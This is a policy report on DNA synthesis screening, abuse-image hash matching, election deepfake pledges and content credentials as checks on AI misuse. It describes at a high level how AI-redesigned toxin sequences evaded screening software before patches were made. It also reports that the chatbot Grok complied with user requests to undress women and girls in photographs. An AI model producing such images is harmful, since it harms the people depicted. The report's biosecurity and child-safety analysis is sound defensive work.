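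Each new restricted model gives defenders a new lead over attackers, so *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes too far in arguing that restricting the best closed models no longer matters much because open-weight ones are catching up. If the leading developers keep giving defenders early access, defenders can stay about half a year ahead. But the lead disappears as soon as one frontier developer releases an equally capable model to everyone without strong safeguards.

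The defenders who most need a head start are often the least able to use it. Meserole warned that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government have weak defences, and that automation could make them worth attacking for the first time. A water company with nobody free to install updates gains little from a six-month lead, so it may need staff or money more than access to a better model.

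## Does cooperation limit biological misuse?

Cooperation has made dangerous DNA harder to buy, but the safeguards still have large gaps. Microsoft researchers, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists found a serious weakness in the software that checks orders, and fixed it before publishing their findings. However, many suppliers may not check orders at all, and no major market appears to require every supplier to do so yet. Biological attacks are too rare for their number to show whether the checks work.

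### Why the main safeguard is outside the AI model

An AI model can explain biology or design a protein, but it can't supply the physical material. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from companies that specialise in making it. Before shipping an order, a supplier can check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, and can use software to check whether the sequence resembles that of a known pathogen or toxin. If the software flags the order, the supplier can ask the customer for more information, refuse the order or report it.

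These checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used, even an open-weight model without safeguards, whereas an AI developer's safeguards cover only its own models. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening compulsory. Signing committed them to little, because the duty would fall on other companies. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, which is more significant because the duty would fall on them, although a supplier that already pays for screening gains if its cheaper rivals have to pay too.

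### Who sets the common rules?

In 2009, five leading suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders and customers in the same way. The US government issued its first guidance a year later, as voluntary "best practice" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A shared protocol matters because a customer refused by one company can try another. In 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned that customers could still do this because companies drew up their lists of dangerous sequences independently.

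The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a philanthropically supported body in Geneva, tries to bring in suppliers that can't afford to build their own screening system. It offers free, open-source software called the Common Mechanism and runs a consortium that works on standards. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, explain that IBBIS chose Switzerland partly so that nobody would associate the tool with one country's system. Some of them work for IBBIS or SecureDNA, which offers another free tool.

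Free software removes only part of the cost. A supplier still needs staff to investigate flagged orders, and careful checks can delay deliveries. A supplier that skips the checks can therefore charge less and deliver faster, which is much the same problem that the AI developers face in the testing game.

### Which countries require screening?

The table shows the position in the main jurisdictions. The entries outside the United States are based on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), which was written before the new American policy came out.

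| | Rule on screening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers | Issued 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| **European Union** | Proposed law would cover every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| **United Kingdom** | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
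| **New Zealand** | Bill would make screening compulsory | Stalled in a dispute over genetic modification |
| **China** | No national policy | BGI, Tsingke and other large suppliers screen as IGSC members |

Under the American policy, a certified supplier must screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will send test orders to check whether suppliers do what they say. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that a buyer that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to watch what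 their staff buy.

But the penalty deters only people who depend on federal grants, and a lone attacker probably doesn't. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening, but Congress had not passed either by mid-November.

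Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to Science coverage reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was concerned about benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't approved, but the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the many already in use.

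The policy could still affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans make 30–40% of the world's purchases, so a foreign supplier that wants American customers has a reason to get certified. Once it has paid for a screening system, it may as well screen all its customers, though it doesn't have to.

### How much of the market screens?

The five companies that founded the IGSC said in 2009 that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity (*World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). But a map by IBBIS, which Zakaria and colleagues cite, shows publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about one in ten.

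Both figures can be roughly right, because a few large companies make most of the DNA. The first figure is old and comes from the companies themselves, while the second misses suppliers that screen without saying so. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from an American research consortium, said that nobody knew the true share. The count of companies is the more worrying figure, because someone who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier that will take the order. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

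Membership of the IGSC doesn't guarantee good screening either. In a test described by Zakaria and colleagues, researchers posed as an invented organisation with no laboratory and placed orders that should have raised concern. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. EBRC found in 2022 that the consortium did not retest members after they joined, which may help explain the result. NIST's test orders should reveal such failures sooner, at least among certified suppliers.

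Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of these caught 90% of dangerous orders, a supplier chosen at random would have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of stopping one. This assumes the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen.

If a refusal has no consequences and the buyer tries up to five suppliers, the chance that all five stop the order is 0.72⁵, or 19%. If the first refusal leads to a police investigation that stops the buyer for good, the chance stays at 72%. In this example, reporting refusals therefore helps more than a modest improvement in the screening software would. But if the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen, the 80% that screen orders provide no protection.

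That is why Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, as Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. The American policy makes this harder because grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who sees a list of them can work out which aren't. The best solution is to certify nearly every supplier, which a rule based on research funding probably can't achieve.

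### The weakness that Microsoft found

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with the protein designer David Baker to test whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would miss it. Virtually all the redesigned sequences passed the checks, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A biosecurity official from the White House's National Security Council read their paper and advised the researchers not to distribute it.

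The researchers kept the details private while they worked with DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and IBBIS to test the software more widely and to write and deploy patches. They published in Science in October 2025, only after the patches were in use. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), reports that the older software could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences and that the patches greatly improved detection. The patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

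| | Redesigned sequences caught |
|---|---|
| First test, 2023 | Almost none |
| After the repairs | 97% of the most dangerous |

The improvement was clearly large, but the two figures don't give its exact size because they come from different tests. The first test covered a single toxin, whereas the 97% comes from a broader trial and counts only the sequences that seemed most likely to work. The other 3% still got through. The study relied on computer predictions, so it is unclear how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

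IBBIS controls access to the study's sensitive data by reviewing who is asking and why, so other researchers can check or extend the work without the data becoming public. The arrangement resembles the coordinated disclosure of weaknesses in cryptography. The fix also spread faster than many fixes to open-source software, probably because the makers of the main screening tools took part in the study. But better screening software has no effect at suppliers that don't screen.

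The repaired screening tools will need further updates. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of them on a harder set of AI-redesigned sequences. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still considers it urgent to find other ways of screening, because the tools depend on comparing orders with sequences already known to be dangerous. Monrad and colleagues, writing for a funder whose main project is screening, add that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are repaired further. They say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust.

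### What do AI developers share about biology?

Developers also try to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies were right to act without proof of danger, because a mistake could do so much harm.

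They increasingly use the same tests to make that decision. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures how well a model solves practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory, and several developers publish their models' scores on it. The Frontier Model Forum has published a preliminary classification of biological safety tests, so that two companies reporting a "red-teaming exercise" mean roughly the same thing. The AI Safety Fund has paid for new biological tests and aims to make evaluations more standardised.

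Even when companies use the same test, each sets its own thresholds. The test questions also have to stay private, because a model trained on them would get a misleading score.

Google DeepMind has tried to connect safeguards on AI tools with the checks on DNA orders. Its SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. A DNA supplier that found the mark could learn that the design came from a participating tool, but it would learn very little from finding no mark, because someone with bad intentions could use a tool that doesn't add one.

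### Does AI help novices in a real laboratory?

Most tests measure a model's knowledge, but the risk of misuse depends on what a person can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled making a virus, using harmless materials.

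The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than how well those safeguards worked. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

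| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected to finish the three core tasks** | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| **Finished the three core tasks** | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| **Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to finishing the core tasks. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

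The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is only weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants were also given the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps someone get past a DNA supplier's checks.

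The result is even less informative about the models of late 2026. Participants in 2025 often struggled to get accurate answers for the harder tasks, and a better model might provide those answers. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show that AI can outperform experts at solving laboratory problems on paper. But models already beat experts on some written tests in 2025, and the novices still failed. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in manual skills that people learn by watching.

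Only another laboratory trial with current models can show how much has changed. Such trials are slow compared with AI development. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Developers could shorten the delay by agreeing on a standard design in advance and starting a trial as soon as a much stronger model is ready.

The trial was itself a joint project that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped to fund. The Forum's members would benefit from a reassuring result, and each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and the funders had no authority over the design, so the funding is unlikely to explain the null result.

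### Can anyone tell whether attacks have become less likely?

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 2% a year without good screening and 1% with it. Screening would then halve the annual risk, but the chance of an attack-free decade would only rise from 82% to 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of whether screening works. A single attack wouldn't prove that screening doesn't work, since even a good safeguard can fail once.

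Better evidence could come from the earlier steps. NIST could publish the share of its test orders that suppliers stop, without naming the suppliers or describing the orders. Police could report how many warnings suppliers sent them and how many led to an investigation. If suppliers stopped a much larger share of test orders in 2028 than in 2026, that would be good evidence that attackers had become less able to buy what they need, but it wouldn't show whether fewer people were trying.

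Screening can't prevent all misuse, even if it covers every supplier. Gronvall points out that people can also modify existing organisms without ordering long pieces of synthetic DNA, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so governments can justify paying for them without knowing how likely an attack is.

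## Does cooperation limit AI-made abuse images and election fakes?

Cooperation makes it harder to keep sharing abuse images that have already been found and recorded. It does much less to stop new images, which AI can produce in seconds. Eleven AI companies promised to prevent such images and report some work on it, but the best-known wave, in January 2026, came from a company that had not joined the agreement. On election fakes, technology companies reported on about two-thirds of what they had promised in 2024. Political campaigns made no such promise, and they spent heavily on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterms.

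About one in 17 American teenagers say they have been victims of fake nude images, according to a survey cited in *Position* (2026), a paper on why child abuse images need new approaches to AI safety.

### How services recognise a known image

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. When an analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse, the charity adds the image's hash to a list. Member services calculate the hash of each picture users upload and block the picture if its hash matches one on the list. They can do this without holding any illegal images.

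An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes the visual pattern instead, so a cropped or resized copy gets nearly the same hash. The service decides how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

IWF's *All-time hash data* reports that the list held 3.2 million hashes at the end of 2025 and that 54 members subscribed to it that year. Some services have millions of users and others very few, so the number of members is a poor measure of coverage. The size of the list shows how much material members can recognise, but it doesn't measure how much they have blocked.

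A newly generated image gets through because its hash isn't on any list. *CaseLinker* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing child abuse cases, calls this a fundamental limit of hash systems. Someone has to find and assess the image before its hash can be listed. IWF does add realistic AI-made images to its list, so sharing can stop them from spreading further. But its staff, who added about 317,000 new hashes in 2025, look at every image before listing it, while people with image generators can make more without waiting for any review. Some services also use classifiers, AI systems that try to recognise abuse in new pictures, but these make mistakes and people have to check their findings.

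The law can help or hinder this cooperation. Codes under Britain's Online Safety Act now require services to use hash matching, which had been voluntary. In the European Union, a temporary exemption from privacy law let companies scan private messages for abuse images until it lapsed in the spring of 2026. That June, Sexton (2026) complained in *Separating fact from fiction* that companies still had no clear legal basis for scanning voluntarily.

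### What eleven companies promised

In April 2024 two charities, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, launched a set of commitments called Safety by Design. Portnoff and Simpson's *Safety by Design* (2025) lists 11 participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Civitai matters more than its size suggests because it hosts image models made by other people.

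The promises cover three stages of a model's life:

- **Developing:** keep abuse images out of training data, test models for misuse, and make it possible to tell where an image came from
- **Deploying:** release models only after checking them for child safety, and block abusive requests
- **Maintaining:** remove harmful tools and material from their services, and pay for research on better protections

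The companies also agreed to publish their progress. Thorn's summary of the first year, also called *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to make abuse images. Google told Thorn that it found abuse images while preparing training data in 2025 and reported them.

The companies supplied this evidence of compliance themselves, and Thorn did not check it. Five companies pointed to reports they had already published, and Thorn analysed a company's remaining work only if the company agreed. The figures also don't show how many attempts succeeded, so a company that blocks 100,000 requests may have stopped nearly all of them or only half.

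Thorn warns that removing abuse images from training data isn't enough, because a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. Developers also have trouble testing whether their models can do this, because the law restricts who may handle or create such material, even for research. The British government plans to let designated bodies run these tests, but IWF points out that companies would have no legal duty to take part.

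The largest gaps are in coverage. Thorn found that model-hosting sites and search engines don't consistently check for abusive tools or hide them from results. In 2025, IWF analysts found sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate illegal images. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

### Is the number of AI-made abuse images growing?

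In the first half of 2026, the latest period reported, IWF analysts found 6,310 realistic AI-made images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The monthly rate was nearly three times that of 2025.

The longer record is less clear. The table uses the annual figures from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figure for still images is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other figures from the IWF's two-year total.

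| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Still images** | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| **Videos** | 13 | 3,443 | Not in the latest figures |
| **Reports containing such material** | 193 | 491 | Not in the latest figures |

The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands. IWF's analysts think people may have switched to video when several open-source video models came out that year. The 2026 rise in still images looks smaller when compared with 2024 than with 2025.

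These are counts of what analysts found by searching or through reports from the public. IWF says its video total depends partly on where its analysts look. If 100,000 images circulated in each of two years, and analysts found 5% in the first and 8% in the second, the count would rise by 60% even though the number of images in circulation stayed the same. Sexton says the charity's numbers reflect the limits of human capacity rather than the true scale. AI-made pictures were only 1% of the abuse images IWF recorded in 2025, though many of them show real children, including known victims of earlier abuse.

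American figures show that report counts can be badly misleading. US law requires online services to report abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 67,000 reports linked to AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of those contained anything investigators could act on.

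Drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had scanned its training data for known abuse images and ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on each report. None of its 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned an AI-made image. Amazon had also set its matching threshold so loosely that many of the reports were false alarms. For six months, newspapers and legislators treated the figure as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images.

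Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. Only around 7,000 clearly concern users who made or possessed AI-made abuse images, and another 30,000 concern attempts. In about 145,000 cases, users gave an existing abuse file to an AI tool without a text prompt.

Companies also often fail to tell NCMEC which material is AI-made. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies reporting material to it labelled only about 11,000. Labels make the reports more useful by helping police decide which pictures may show a child they need to rescue.

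None of these counts can show whether Safety by Design reduced harm, but they make it hard to argue that the promises have brought the problem under control, especially since much of the material comes from open-source models that no company supervises. Asking young people the same survey questions every year would be a better measure because the results don't depend on where analysts look. Reports from victims are a partial substitute. British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been edited without AI.

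### Grok and the regulators

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot of its parent company, xAI. Users asked Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and "sexualised" includes some legal images, so its estimate isn't comparable with IWF's counts. The estimate still suggests that the harm from one popular product can outweigh much careful work elsewhere.

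xAI is not among the 11 companies in Safety by Design, but it was subject to the law wherever it operated. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission did so on 26 January.

X first restricted some image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In early February, Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images of people who hadn't consented. The timing suggests government pressure mattered, though X also faced public outrage and the risk that Apple and Google would remove its app from their stores.

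### What did the law add?

The outrage over the Grok images also led to an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the ban in May. It has applied since 2 December 2026.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a ban that covers AI-made child abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented. Companies may not sell an AI system in the EU to make such material, or sell any AI system there without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so. Users may not make such material with AI systems either. The rule on reasonable measures matters most for a product like Grok, whose maker can say it never intended the tool to undress people. Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can cost up to €35 million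 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The law therefore improves on Safety by Design by covering companies that never signed anything and by attaching a large penalty to a duty that had been voluntary. It is too early for evidence of an effect, and regulators have yet to establish what counts as a "reasonable" measure. The Safety by Design promises could help them decide, because they describe precautions that leading companies have already said they can take. Thorn has also worked with UK AISI on a safety protocol intended to make outside audits easier.

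The ban will be hardest to enforce against anonymous websites outside the EU and people who run an open-weight model at home. For those people, laws against the images themselves matter more. But IWF notes that AI-made abuse images still aren't illegal in every EU country, and a directive that would change this has not yet passed. Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to create such images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

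### The Munich election accord

Technology companies also tried a voluntary approach to election fakes. At a security conference in Munich on 16 February 2024, 20 companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against AI-made fakes that deceive voters, as PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports. The group later grew to 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Their eight commitments included developing tools to identify AI-made content, detecting fakes on their platforms, sharing what they learned and telling the public what they were doing.

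A year later, the Brennan Center, a left-leaning policy institute in New York, compared the promises with what companies said they had done. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used three sources: replies to a US senator, updates on the accord's website, and answers to the center's own questions. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported.

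Companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average. About 85% of them replied to the senator, but fewer than half sent an update for the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Some answers had little detail. For example, X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but didn't describe what they did.

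Like the scores for the White House commitments, the 66.4% is based on what companies said about themselves, and the center accepted every claim as true. The companies had promised transparency, however, so failing to report did break at least one commitment. The center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. The accord can't be credited for that, because nobody knows how many more fakes there would have been without it.

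### AI in the 2026 midterms

The Munich accord covered the 2024 elections and applied to companies that make AI or run platforms. By 2026, much of the AI-made material came from political campaigns and their allies. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so the increase may partly reflect sparse records for that year. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

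By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% carried no disclosure that AI was used, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The true share may be higher, because unlabelled AI-made videos are easier for researchers to miss.

Not every unlabeled advertisement deceived people. Some campaigns used AI as a cheap replacement for stock footage, such as shots of a busy factory. Others went much further, including one that fabricated a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The figures measure how common undisclosed AI was, not whether it changed any votes.

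Election fakes are harder to restrict under American law than abuse images, because the Constitution strongly protects political speech. More than half the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive ones for violating free speech. Requiring labels on AI-made advertisements would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban.

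### Can a file carry proof of where it came from?

Content credentials are a common technical standard for labelling. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, maintains it. The process has three steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made or changed the file.
2. It adds a hash of the picture to the record and signs the record with a secret digital key.
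3. Someone who opens the file can use software to check the signature and calculate the hash again. If anyone has altered the picture or the record since, the check fails.

A valid credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is truthful. For example, someone could use a certified camera to photograph a fake on a screen.

The record is also easy to lose, because screenshots don't include it and many platforms strip it from uploaded files. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with content credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see this. Companies kept their White House commitment to mark AI-made audio and images better than their other commitments, but a mark does little for viewers if the platform removes or hides it.

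Many generators add no record. Thorn found that adoption of such marks in open-source releases was "nearly zero". The European Commission notes that EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI-made content, and visible labels on deepfakes, since 2 August 2026. But someone who wants to deceive can use an older model that adds neither.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made fakes. If 60 of them come from tools that add a mark, and half of those marks survive, 30 fakes will have a mark and 70 won't. The feed then has 970 unmarked pictures, 70 of which are fake. An unmarked picture therefore has about a 7% chance of being fake, compared with 10% for any picture in the feed, so a missing mark offers little reassurance.

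Hidden watermarks in a picture can survive a screenshot, and some companies combine them with credentials so that software can recover a lost credential record. CyberScoop reported in 2024 that experts considered watermarks immature and easy to bypass. For now, credentials are probably more useful for proving that a picture is real than for exposing a fake. If a news agency signs every photograph it publishes, an editor has good reason to doubt an unsigned one attributed to it.
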